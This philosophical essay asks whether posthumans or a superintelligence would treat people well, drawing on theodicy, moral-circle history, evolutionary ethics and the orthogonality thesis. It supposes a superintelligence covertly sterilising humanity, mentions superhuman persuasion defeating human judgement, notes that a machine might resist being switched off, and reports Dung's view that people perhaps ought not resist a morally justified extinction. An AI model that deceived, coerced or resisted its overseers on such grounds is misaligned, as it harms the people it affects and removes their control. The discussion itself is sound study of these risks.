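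Philo argues that we could never infer such a God from the world we see, though he does not deny that one is possible. He describes a house in which the windows, doors, stairs and passages cause noise, confusion, darkness and extremes of heat and cold. Even if the architect proves that changing any one door would make things worse, visitors will still blame him, because he could have planned the whole house differently. Someone who already had solid proof of the architect's goodness might suppose that the faults had an explanation beyond his own understanding. But someone who has only the house to go on has to judge "from what he knows, not from what he is ignorant of". Likewise, if we have independent grounds for thinking posthumans good, the possibility that they have reasons we cannot see may help us keep that belief, but it cannot give us the belief in the first place.

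### Mansel's doubt and Mill's refusal

Henry Mansel defended Demea's position in *The Limits of Religious Thought Examined in Eight Lectures*, which he delivered at Oxford in 1858. In a later preface, he lists facts that any believer has to face, including that good people suffer, the wicked prosper, and the guilty ruin the innocent. He is sure that these facts are compatible with God's infinite goodness, though "we know not how". But he thinks we cannot explain them if man's finite goodness is the "sole and sufficient type" of God's.

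In *Lecture VII*, Mansel argues against Kant's view that the moral law binds every possible rational being. "I can imagine other minds only by first assuming their likeness to my own," he writes, so a law that seems to hold for all minds may hold only for ours. He points out that some duties depend on human circumstances. The commandment against killing presupposes that people can die, and the one against stealing that they own things. We have to forgive one another partly because we need forgiveness ourselves and tend to exaggerate our own injuries, and neither is true of God.

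These examples show less than he wants, because circumstances can change which acts a principle forbids without changing the principle. Posthumans who could restore one another from backups might reasonably have a different rule about killing posthumans. But humans would still stay dead if killed, so the reason for not killing us would be the same as before.

Another of his arguments is harder to dismiss. Critics had objected that a merciful God would pardon sinners without requiring Christ's sacrifice. Mansel asks us to imagine that the Bible had taught this instead. The same critics, he thinks, would have complained that it made sin look trivial and encouraged carelessness. If our moral sense can find fault with every possible scheme, we should not rely on it completely to reject any one of them. Mansel still treats the moral sense as one important piece of evidence among several, and he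 allows that some doctrines are so bad that God cannot have revealed them.

John Stuart Mill answered Mansel in 1865, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy*. He argues that saying God's goodness may differ in kind from human goodness is just saying that God may not be good. God's goodness may be far greater in degree, but infinite goodness must still be goodness, as infinite space must still be space. Mill refuses to call any being good who is not good in the sense he uses for his fellow creatures, and if such a being can sentence him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go". He also points out that Mansel himself needs the human meaning, because we can believe a revelation only if the God who gives it is truthful in the ordinary sense.

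Mill seems to me clearly right about the word.

Calling a being good in a sense that we cannot explain gives nobody a reason to trust it. But Mill's rule settles only what we should call the being, and a being that he refuses to call good may still rule the universe. His rule is also compatible with the strongest part of Mansel's view, since a being that is good in Mill's sense might do unfamiliar things in unfamiliar circumstances.

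*Good-bye to the problem of evil, hello to the problem of veracity* defends Mansel on a narrower point, that what makes a thing good of its kind varies with the kind. Aristotle ties this goodness to the thing's *ergon*, its characteristic work. The point holds for knives and nurses, and it reveals an ambiguity in forecasts about machines. A good paperclip maximiser makes a great many paperclips. If "a good superintelligence" means one that does superbly what such minds do, the phrase implies competence, and whether it also implies kindness depends on what such minds do.

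### A perfect being with no duty to rescue

Two modern philosophers of religion call God good but deny that human moral norms bind him. Brian Davies, a Dominican friar, argues in *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006) that God is not a moral agent. People have duties because of the kind of beings they are and the relations they stand in. Because God is the source of everything that exists, he is not a member of the moral community who might behave well or badly. Davies follows Aquinas in holding that God is good as the source of all the goodness in creatures. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask why a good God neglected his duty to the dying child, or to infer from God's goodness that he will save the next one.

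Mark Murphy, in *God's Own Ethics* (2017), reaches a similar result, but one that allows more predictions. He distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that require it. A justifying reason makes an act sensible, but someone who doesn't act on it makes no mistake. A requiring reason makes it a mistake not to act unless something outweighs it. If you have a spare concert ticket, the pleasure it would give a stranger justifies handing it over, but you may also leave the seat empty. If you walk past a toddler drowning in a shallow pond, her danger requires you to pull her out.

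Murphy argues that the welfare of creatures gives God justifying reasons to promote it, but not requiring ones. A perfect being would be just as perfect if it had created nothing, so its perfection does not require that creatures exist or that their lives go well. But he thinks God has requiring reasons never to intend harm to a creature, either as an end or as a means. Murphy's God could therefore allow an epidemic as a side effect of natural laws, but could not give a child the plague to teach her neighbours patience. This standard differs from ours, but Murphy has spelled it out, so it excludes some actions.

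An obvious objection is that such a God need not be loving. He could watch every creature suffer, help none of them, and still be perfect. Murphy largely accepts this. On his account, God freely chooses to love us beyond what perfection demands, and might not have done so. This view may be coherent, and some believers will find a freely given love more moving than a necessary one. But it also means that nobody can infer from the definition of God that he loves us, so a believer needs other evidence, such as a promise.

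Forecasters who expect callous posthumans cannot simply borrow Murphy's argument, because it depends on God being perfect and the source of all other goods, and posthumans would be neither. Having much more power than someone does not by itself cancel a duty to rescue them, and in ordinary life it usually strengthens that duty. However, some explanations of human morality would not apply to a superintelligence, just as they do not apply to God. If we keep our promises only because we need one another's help, a mind that needs nobody's help would not have that reason to keep its own.

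### A superintelligence that ends human reproduction

Suppose that a superintelligence puts a substance into the world's water that painlessly makes everyone infertile and has no other effect. Everyone now alive lives a long and comfortable life, but in a little over a century no one is left. The superintelligence says that what it has done is good.

The machine may be using "good" to mean whatever serves its own goals, in which case we can't infer from its announcement whether we should approve. But suppose it says it means what we mean, and that it has discovered that every child conceived from now on would inherit a disorder causing decades of untreatable pain. Biologists could look for the disorder. If they found it, and found no way to prevent it, many people who were horrified at first would reconsider. The machine would then have had values much like ours and better knowledge of the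 facts. We could confirm this by seeing whether it restored fertility once someone found a cure.

Now suppose that the machine offers an argument and no new facts. The philosopher David Benatar gave one in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm, because a person who never exists avoids the pains of life and misses nothing. Few people accept this conclusion, but Benatar supports it with judgements that many share, such as that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. A machine that used this argument might have different values from ours, or it might have followed some of our own values further than we have.

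To find out which, we could watch how it handles the argument. If it goes on making copies of itself that can suffer, either it does not believe the argument or the argument does not motivate it. If it ignores a good objection, the argument is probably not its real reason. A machine with better moral knowledge would also tend to show it on other questions. It might point out a contradiction in our views that we had missed, or correctly predict which of our opinions we would drop after thinking them over. A record like that would give some support to its judgement about reproduction, where we cannot yet follow its reasoning.

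In a third version, we agree with the machine about every fact and can find no flaw in its logic, but it gives no weight to something we care about, such as whether humanity continues. The disagreement would show only that its values differ from ours. The machine might still be right, if there are moral truths and it has seen one we have missed, but its intelligence alone would not show that it is right.

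The word "painlessly" can also obscure the question of consent. Even if it would be better for humanity to end, it does not follow that a machine may end it without asking. Someone convinced by Benatar might still think that people should decide for themselves whether to have children. The machine would also have to justify deceiving and coercing people, which an argument about the value of existence does not do.

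### Whether we could endorse its reasons

These cases suggest that a greater mind counts as good if we would endorse its reasons once it had explained them. This test leaves room for moral progress, since we don't have to agree with the act beforehand. It also satisfies Mill's rule, because the reasons have to count as good by a standard we can recognise.

The main difficulty is that a superintelligence might be able to talk us into anything. How much our endorsement is worth depends on how often we would endorse bad reasons:

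odds after endorsement = odds before × (chance we endorse good reasons ÷ chance we endorse bad ones)

Suppose we start with a 50 per cent probability that the machine's reasons are good. If people endorse good reasons 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 10 per cent of the time, their endorsement raises the probability to 90 per cent. If the machine is so persuasive that they endorse good reasons 95 per cent of the time and bad ones 90 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to about 51 per cent. We could check for this by having the machine argue the opposite case, equally hard, to a second group who have not heard the original argument. If both groups are convinced, neither endorsement is strong evidence. Mansel's imaginary Bible is a version of the same check for refusals, since if critics would reject either doctrine, their rejection of one is weak evidence against it.

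Some reasons may also be too hard for us to follow. A four-year-old cannot endorse the reasons for her vaccination, but she can when she is twenty, so it seems fair for the test to count what we would endorse after learning more. This is safe only up to a point, because a cult recruit also endorses the cult's reasons by the end of his training. If we had to become posthuman to understand the machine, the endorsement would come from posthumans whose values might have changed along the way. The test is more trustworthy when the learning consists of facts and inferences that we can check one at a time.

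The result also depends on whose endorsement counts. Many slaveholders heard the case for abolition and rejected it, and if only their endorsement had counted, the test would have classed the abolitionists' morality as alien. Failing the test shows that a mind's values differ from those of the people consulted, who may themselves be wrong, so the test is better at detecting shared values than moral truth.

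Most hopeful forecasts are about shared values, though, so a forecaster can use the test to define "good". "Posthumans will be good" could mean that they will act only for reasons that informed people, including those harmed by the act, could endorse without manipulation. Good posthumans in this sense would not simulate the Black Death for entertainment. They might simulate it to prevent a worse plague, but only if the simulated peasants, knowing everything, could accept that as a reason for what happened to them. A forecaster who thinks the peasants' agreement is unnecessary is predicting a different kind of goodness and should say so.

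## Testing the argument that posthumans would inherit and widen our morality

One reason to expect posthumans to be kind is that they would descend from us, and our moral circle seems to be growing. If they inherited our concern for others and kept extending it, they might come to care about simulated people too.

Gualeni's posthuman morality hypothesis is that technological and moral advance are likely to go together. As part of this, he expects an advanced civilisation to accept a basic duty to protect the autonomy and integrity of any being that can express its own interests, whatever that being is made of. As examples of the "current tendencies" behind this expectation, he cites five works by scholars who take the moral claims of artificial beings seriously, one of them his own. But people who write about robot rights are not representative of humanity, or of the people who would own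 the computers.

His comparison with perfect being theology does not fill the gap. He counts ethical maturity among the "defining traits" of an advanced civilisation, so the hypothesis is true of advanced civilisations by definition. We would still not know whether civilisations with enormous computers are advanced in this sense.

Facal offers an argument where Gualeni has mainly an assumption. It has four steps:

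1. Only a cooperative civilisation could build simulations on the scale of a world.
2. Cooperation requires altruism towards one's partners.
3. Altruism towards partners tends to spread to outsiders, probably including conscious simulated people.
4. A civilisation with such wide altruism would not inflict widespread suffering on the people it simulates.

He bases the second step on the psychologist Joshua Greene's view that human brains have automatic programs that make cooperation possible, including concern for others, attention to reputation and a readiness to punish cheats. For the third, he cites Michael Tomasello's account, in which early human groups split into smaller bands as they grew. These bands still belonged to one tribe, and people began to treat members of other bands as they treated their own. The fourth step depends on whether the simulators might have hidden reasons as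 well as on their values, so only the first three are tested here.

### From Hierocles to the suffrage charts

The image of a moral circle goes back at least to the second century, when the Stoic philosopher Hierocles described our duties as concentric circles, with the self in the middle, then close family, more distant relatives, the local community, other cities, the country and finally the human race. In his *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky described the circle as expanding over time. He wrote that benevolence at first embraces only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals.

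Peter Singer took up the idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepted that evolution made us altruistic towards our relatives, but thought that ethical reasoning had to extend this concern to others. He argued that we can justifiably stop widening the circle only when it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. This claim about where we ought to stop doesn't establish where other civilisations will stop, which Facal's argument requires. Singer also attributes the widening to reasoning, whereas Facal attributes it mostly to cooperation.

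Much of Facal's historical evidence comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker and from Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*. The main figures are striking:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murders in Europe per 100,000 people a year | About 35 in 1300 | About 3 |
| Slavery | Legal in many societies for most of history | Illegal everywhere (Mauritania was the last country to abolish it, in 1981) |
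| Judicial torture | An accepted method of investigation in medieval Europe | Officially abolished in Europe and most of the world over about 400 years |
| Women's vote in national elections | No country before New Zealand in 1893 | Almost every country that holds elections |
| Democracy | No country in 1800, by modern standards | About half of countries by 2011 |

Some of these measures are better evidence of a wider moral circle than others. Stronger courts and police can reduce murder without making anyone care about more people, and many medieval murderers probably killed neighbours who were already inside their moral circle. The abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote are better evidence, because they changed the standing of whole groups. But laws can change before conduct does, and millions of people still do forced labour.

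Facal is right that the record shows the expansion of the moral circle to be "indeed possible". But he goes on to conclude that the simulators' benevolence is "a safe bet", and showing that such expansion can happen is not nearly enough to support that conclusion.

### Good partners and bad neighbours

Facal writes that "cooperation among a group of malevolent beings would be impossible." That is probably true if they are malevolent towards one another, but people can cooperate well with their partners while treating everyone else terribly.

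In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin explained why this combination is so common. A tribe in which murder, robbery and treachery were frequent would fall apart, so its members condemn these acts among themselves. They have no such reason to condemn them when the victims belong to another tribe, and may even honour the murderer. Darwin's examples show a Victorian's prejudices about the peoples he calls savages, but he found the same pattern in the nations he considered most civilised. Until recently, he wrote, even they had not regarded slavery as a crime, especially because the slaves generally belonged to a different race from their masters.

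Advanced technology doesn't require kindness even towards all the people who build it. Concentration camp prisoners built V-2 rockets as slave labourers, and a V-2 was the first rocket to reach space. The engineers had to cooperate with one another, but guards could terrorise the prisoners into working. So Facal's first step may be true while his second holds only for some of the people involved.

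The largest present example of harm to outsiders is farming. Four Paws (2026), an animal welfare group, reports from United Nations data that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered for meat in 2024, including 78.5 billion chickens. That is more than ten animals for every person alive. According to Our World in Data (2024), the number has risen continuously for sixty years and excludes the male chicks that the egg industry kills. Green Queen, a news site, reports a Sentience Institute estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals, or 94 per cent of all farmed animals including fish, live on factory farms. Our World in Data also reports that many of the chickens grow so fast that after six weeks they struggle to stand for long.

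Facal correctly notes that animals have gained some legal rights. Over the same decades, however, the number of animals in factory farms grew along with concern for animals. A forecaster who looked only at what people wrote about animals would have predicted much better treatment than they got. Gualeni infers how posthumans would treat artificial beings from what a few scholars now write about them, and that inference could fail in the same way.

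A hopeful forecaster could reply that people farm chickens because they want cheap meat, and very few want the chickens to suffer. Posthumans might be rich enough to get whatever they wanted without hurting anybody. This reply has some merit, but so far people have slaughtered more animals as the world has become richer. Wealth would also make simulations more affordable, so a weak motive, such as idle curiosity about the Black Death, might be enough for someone to run one.

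Factory farming shows that beings who cooperate with one another are not necessarily kind to everyone, but it does not show that posthumans would treat us as we treat chickens. To predict that, we would need some reason to think that posthumans would want something from us that they could get only by hurting us, or that they would hurt us through neglect.

### A small sample

Facal thinks that the human trend is "exportable" to any collaborative civilisation. Here the sample is one species. Suppose we start with no idea what proportion of technological species widen their moral circles, so that every proportion from none to all seems equally likely. If we then count humanity as one randomly chosen species that has done so, a standard rule due to Laplace gives the probability that the next species will do so too:

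(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

There would still be a one in four chance that fewer than half of such species widen their moral circles. Even this calculation is too favorable to Facal's argument, because humanity has not yet reached the stage his simulators have reached.

Countries that copy one another are not independent cases, so the large number of countries in the charts is weaker evidence than one might expect. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, attributes part of the shift to experiences that many societies shared, such as the world wars, and to conformity within a global culture. On this view, the charts might look quite different if another culture had become dominant.

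The trend also looks less steady over a longer period. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, follows anthropologists who think that early human bands had tyrannical alpha males, as chimpanzees do. At some point hunter-gatherers overthrew these males and enforced equality, at least among adult men, though they were often violent towards other groups. Farming then brought back hierarchy, and militaristic farming societies absorbed or exterminated the egalitarian bands they met. If this history is right, modern equality is partly a return to an older equality that farming had reversed for thousands of years. Posthumans could change the economy at least as much as farming did.

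### Who made the circle widen

Whether the widening would continue depends on what caused it. Cofnas gives two main causes. The first is that people dislike abuse and fight it when they have the power to. Black Americans, for example, played a major part in the civil rights movement, women in women's liberation and colonised peoples in ending empires. The second is that people find it easier to empathise with others as their societies become safer and richer.

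The philosopher Peter Railton expects societies, over the long run, to take account of the interests of groups that can mobilise. Simulated people could hardly do this, since they cannot strike or riot against simulators whose existence they can only guess at, and the simulators could edit or delete any who became troublesome. Ordinary humans living among posthumans would have a little more leverage, but it would shrink as posthumans came to need their labour less. If moral concern widened in human history mainly because excluded groups had bargaining power, we should expect posthumans' concern to extend little further than the groups that can bargain with them.

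Organising by excluded groups cannot fully explain why moral concern has widened, because people have become more concerned about animals, which do not organise. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who raise this objection, attribute the change to greater security. They argue that humans evolved to exclude outsiders who threaten them with disease, violence or competition, and to include them when conditions are less harsh. This explanation gives more support to the hopeful forecast, since posthumans would have little to fear from people inside a computer.

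But security has often failed to make people generous. Huemer points out that past aristocrats were wealthy and safe, yet they oppressed everyone else. Cofnas adds that men oppressed women because they had more power and did not need to take women's preferences into account, not because they saw women as dangerous outsiders. Posthumans would be in much the same position towards us. Concern for animals, which fits the security explanation best, has also helped animals much less than mobilisation helped women and colonised peoples.

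Institutions such as courts, elections and a free press also help weaker people use whatever power they have and whatever sympathy others feel for them. Posthumans might keep these institutions, but Facal's argument from cooperation does not show that they would, because people can also cooperate under a dictator.

### Darwin's bees

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to ours. After giving in to a brief impulse such as hunger at the expense of its lasting attachment to the group, it would remember what it had done and feel miserable. This supports Facal, but Darwin did not expect every such animal to acquire the same conscience. If humans grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters,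 and nobody would think of interfering.

The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that the passage made the brutality of bees moral, as the Darwin Correspondence Project recounts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin answered that many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls, so he doubted that the method would be milder.

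Sidgwick's bee is in effect a posthuman, because it has outgrown its ancestors' instincts by thinking about them. Darwin himself believed that reason widens sympathy. Once small tribes have united into nations, he wrote, people need only "the simplest reason" to see that they should extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they have never met. After that, only "an artificial barrier" keeps them from extending those sympathies to people of all nations. But he noticed that great differences in appearance or habits delay this for a long time, and he thought kindness to animals was among the last virtues people acquired.

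Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) explains why reflection might not help the bee. She argues that natural selection shaped basic tendencies, such as feeling drawn to feed one's young, and that these influence what we judge to be right when we think about it, though she does not claim that genes dictate our opinions. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only for its use to the community. We reflect by judging some of our values by others, so a bee that reflected would still be using a bee's values to judge.

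Street argues against moral realism, the view that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are. If natural selection had nothing to do with these truths, it would have pushed us towards them only by an extraordinary coincidence. A realist can answer that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt obliged to look after their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct.

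Whether or not there are moral truths of the realist's kind, minds with different histories may end up with different moralities, though within limits. Street notes that creatures inclined to jump off cliffs or attack their own young would soon die out, and she thinks the tendency to repay favours also has an evolutionary explanation. An evolved, cooperative species would therefore probably value some of the things we value, which supports part of Facal's second step.

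Huemer's realist reply would save more of the argument. Evolution and tribal loyalty both favour relatives and one's own group, so they seem unlikely to have instilled the belief that all persons are moral equals. Yet societies around the world have been moving towards that belief, as they moved from many myths about how the Earth formed to one account. Huemer explains this by saying that people slowly discovered that the belief is true. If he is right, thoughtful bees might discover it too, and so might aliens who share no ancestors with us.

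This would strongly support Gualeni's hypothesis, but it has two weaknesses. First, Cofnas can explain the same convergence by bargaining and empathy, and Hopster also argues that the history makes better sense without mind-independent moral truths. Second, the forecaster would need to explain why a mind that discovered moral equality would act on it, since people who know how factory farms treat chickens still buy the chickens.

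### A second inheritance

Even if evolution made us cooperative, it also made us compete with one another. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces all values to the fact that living things must constantly maintain themselves or die. Natural selection has given them internal mechanisms, which he calls vicarious selectors, that reject harmful options before they can kill. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. He argues that because organisms also had to compete for resources, selection promoted selfishness and, in social animals, a drive for dominance.

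Facal explains altruism by our history of cooperation and infers that simulators with a similar history would be altruistic. By the same reasoning, they would also be competitive and fond of status, but he counts only the pleasant traits. We can't infer from the historical charts which of these tendencies would govern another species' treatment of simulated people.

Heylighen focuses mainly on AI systems, which do not maintain their own bodies and did not evolve by competing to survive. Their makers select them for usefulness. He therefore concludes that they have no drive of their own to dominate or exterminate us. Pinker and LeCun made a less detailed version of this objection to forecasts of machines that seek power.

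Like theirs, his argument removes the evolutionary reason to expect machines to be kind. Heylighen thinks language models get their values from human text instead, but that is a separate reason, unrelated to whether cooperation makes a species benevolent.

He also rejects instrumental convergence. He argues that a machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, hurricanes, each living person and all the interactions between them, which no possible computer could do. This is a good argument against a perfect planner but a much weaker one against an imperfect planner, because a burglar can cut the alarm wire without first listing everything that might go wrong. Similarly, a machine with a long task could notice that it will fail if someone switches it off, without any inborn fear of death.

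Heylighen's account also suggests how machines could become rivalrous like us. If AI systems copied themselves with variations and competed for computing power, the variants best at obtaining it would spread. Selection for usefulness would then be replaced by selection for survival, which he blames for selfishness in animals.

### How much depends on ancestry

The argument from inheritance is strongest for enhanced humans. Someone with a human brain, human parents and a much better memory would probably keep most of our moral beliefs and the feelings that make us act on them. The main uncertainty is what people would choose to change. A technology that could strengthen compassion could presumably weaken it too, and an army or an ambitious company might prefer people with less of it. Enhanced humans would also inherit our tendency to exclude some beings from moral concern. Unenhanced people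 could appeal to family ties and a shared history, but simulated people might get no more moral consideration than chickens get now.

An uploaded mind is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. At first it would be even more like us than an enhanced human, because its character need not have changed. Its morality would depend largely on whose brain was modelled, so a million copies of one ruthless founder would all inherit that founder's morality. If uploads are conscious, they would know from their own experience that a mind made of software can suffer, which should make them readier than we are to care about simulated people. But a mind with thousands of near-identical copies might come to see deleting one as no great loss, somewhat as Darwin's bees would see killing a brother, and it might judge other people's deaths by the same standard.

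Aliens would not be descended from us, so only Facal's general claim about cooperative species applies to them. It gives some reason to expect that they would have a conscience of some kind and that partners would reciprocate. The content of that conscience could still be as strange as the bees', and human history adds only one case in favour of its widening. That case could support a probability of about two in three at most that the aliens' moral circle would widen at all, and it would have to widen further to include people in a simulation.

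Even the first step can fail for machines designed from scratch. Facal thinks a lone malevolent simulator is unlikely, because one person would not have the resources to simulate a universe. A superintelligence might have them, and it could use many copies of itself to do the work without needing the goodwill of any partner. The copies could cooperate simply because they shared a goal. The machine's builders might be as cooperative and kind as Facal hopes, but it would inherit those qualities only if they had found a way to build them in.

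## Testing the argument that greater intelligence brings moral motives

Someone who expects a machine with no human ancestors to be kind needs a reason other than inheritance, and a popular one is intelligence. Clever people tend to reason better about most things, so perhaps they also reason better about right and wrong, and a mind far cleverer than any person would reason about them best. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett suspect that many people assume something like this about AI systems without saying so.

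The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), repeats a historical example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left and spoke out against Hitler. This is weaker evidence than it looks that intelligence brings moral motives. Many of those scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had driven them from their posts, so they didn't need unusual moral insight to oppose it. The Nobel-winning physicist Philipp Lenard was an ardent Nazi. And the scientists who did recognize that Nazism was wrong already had human consciences, like the gifted children in *Solace*.

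### Four premises

To get from intelligence to good treatment, a forecaster needs four claims:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A far more intelligent mind would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them.
4. They favour treating us well.

The claim that there are moral truths is called moral realism, and Street attacked it with her argument from evolution. Realists think that torturing a child for fun would be wrong even if everyone alive approved of it, while anti-realists think its wrongness depends in some way on somebody's attitudes. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65 per cent of the specialists on this question accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism.

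A mind could be superb at science and still fail to find moral truths. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will eventually see a bridge collapse, but no comparable event shows a moral theorist that a theory is wrong. Someone who expects greater intelligence to bring moral motives could reply that mathematicians catch one another's mistakes by reasoning, without physical tests. If moral truths can be found in the same way, a superintelligence should be very good at finding them.

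Philosophers have long disagreed about whether discovering moral truths would move a superintelligence to act on them. Suppose Ruth says that she ought to give a tenth of her income to famine relief, but feels no inclination to do it and never does. Externalists can accept that she believes what she says, because they think that a moral belief moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as the desire to be decent. Strong internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it, so Ruth either feels a slight pull that her other wishes outweigh or does not really believe what she is saying. In the same survey, about 41 per cent of the specialists favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism. Even if strong internalism is true, it guarantees only that a superintelligence that sincerely made moral judgements would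 have some motivation to act on them, which may not be enough.

A superintelligence that acted on the moral truths could also harm us. If total happiness is all that matters, it might be right to replace us with minds that get more happiness from the same electricity. Dung accepts that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause our extinction if our extinction were good, and that we probably ought not to resist it in that case. He may be right, but people who say that a superintelligence will be too wise to harm us rarely have this in mind.

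### What the premises add up to

Suppose a forecaster gives moral realism a 60 per cent chance. If there are moral truths, she thinks it 80 per cent likely that a superintelligence would find them. If it found them, she thinks it 50 per cent likely that it would act on them, and if it did, 50 per cent likely that they favour treating us well. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the premises combine:

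0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

This 12 per cent is hard to raise by much. If she became certain of moral realism and changed nothing else, she would get 20 per cent. To reach even odds, she would need to be about 84 per cent confident in each of the four premises.

She also has to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists. If they have good reason to be, then assuming realism should lower her estimate of the chance that moral beliefs would motivate a superintelligence. Someone who just multiplied the survey percentages would miss this.

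The 12 per cent is the chance of a benevolent superintelligence by one route, not the overall chance. On the same figures, there is another 12 per cent chance that the machine finds the moral truths and acts on them, but doesn't treat us well because they don't favour doing so. In the remaining 76 per cent of cases, moral truth has no influence, and the machine's conduct depends on other things, such as how its makers designed it. If they made it kind in half of those cases, the overall chance of good treatment would be 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.50. If they made it kind in only a tenth, the chance would be about 0.20.

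### The orthogonality thesis

The standard reply to people who expect intelligence to bring goodness is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that possible agents "can freely vary" in intelligence and final goals, so that "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

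Given that meaning, his main argument is that an intelligent planner searches for actions that will bring about a result, and it can do this for any result. A program that finds the fastest way to a hospital can also find the fastest way to a bank that the driver intends to rob. So we can conceive of a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

An opponent may say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire moral beliefs, and that these would motivate it to act morally. If Hume was right that beliefs never motivate action without some desire, this objection fails. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, however. Even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override them. An extremely intelligent agent might also never acquire such beliefs, perhaps because it lacks a faculty needed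 to grasp moral truths fully. Or its makers might build it so differently from us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

Bostrom answers an example of Derek Parfit's in a similar way. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, and so intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

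The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis describes which minds are possible, but it cannot predict which ones will exist, because that depends on who builds them and how. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The thesis therefore contradicts the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but it is compatible with the view that one would probably be good and does not support the forecast that one would probably be bad.

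Showing which motives a superintelligence could have does not establish which it probably will have. On that second question, Bostrom argues that it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour. Kindness might serve the machine's other purposes, an early benevolent disposition might last, or the machine might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each insufficient or unlikely unless the designers deliberately provide for it.

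### Minds that can question their goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger from intelligent machines depends on using "intelligence" in two different senses. The claim that machines might become intelligent enough to overpower us is about general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have. The orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has. A generally intelligent being can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. Since humans can do this, a mind that exceeds us in general intelligence should be able to as well, and it might notice that there is little point in covering the Earth with paperclips.

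This is a good warning against assuming that a superintelligence would be single-minded, or that it would be wise. But an AI may need only instrumental intelligence to be dangerous. Dung notes that an AI system might overpower humanity by being better than us in a few strategically important domains. A machine that far surpassed us at engineering and persuasion could do a lot of damage without reasoning about whether its actions were right.

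Some Kantian philosophers go further than Müller and Cannon and hold that any agent who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby committed to ethics. If they are right, and if an intelligent agent has to be consistent, every superintelligence will be ethical. We would then have less control over its values, but making it more rational would improve them. The usual counterexample, from Allan Gibbard, is a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

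Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from assumptions that Bostrom already accepts. He starts from the fact that nobody can write out a complex goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips only 20 nanometres long, or clips in a simulated world. If a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, the machine becomes considerably less threatening, because it will have to preserve some paper and some people.

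Since the designers cannot specify the goal completely, the machine has to learn the rest. But learning requires some standard for getting things right, and if a further goal supplies the standard, then that was the machine's real final goal all along. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. His solution is that the standard could be coherence, which means fitting beliefs and aims together without treating any of them as untouchable. When Scrooge comes to value warm cheer over cold cash, for example, most readers think that his fundamental values have changed, and changed for the better. If a machine also has to reason about its final goals in order to learn them, ethics gets a foothold. (In *Machines learning values* (2020), Petersen still lists how a system could learn its final values among the philosophical problems for this approach.)

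Petersen does not think coherence is enough to rule out Caligula. He adds that any superintelligence would have certain beliefs that lead a coherent reasoner to ethics, and he introduces this argument with Street's version of Parfit's man, whom she calls Hortense. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen concludes that her plans are incoherent over time, and that someone with settled plans must be able to count on her later selves to cooperate. If so, Hortense is bad at planning as well as odd in her preferences, and the distinction between intelligence and goals is less sharp than Bostrom thinks.

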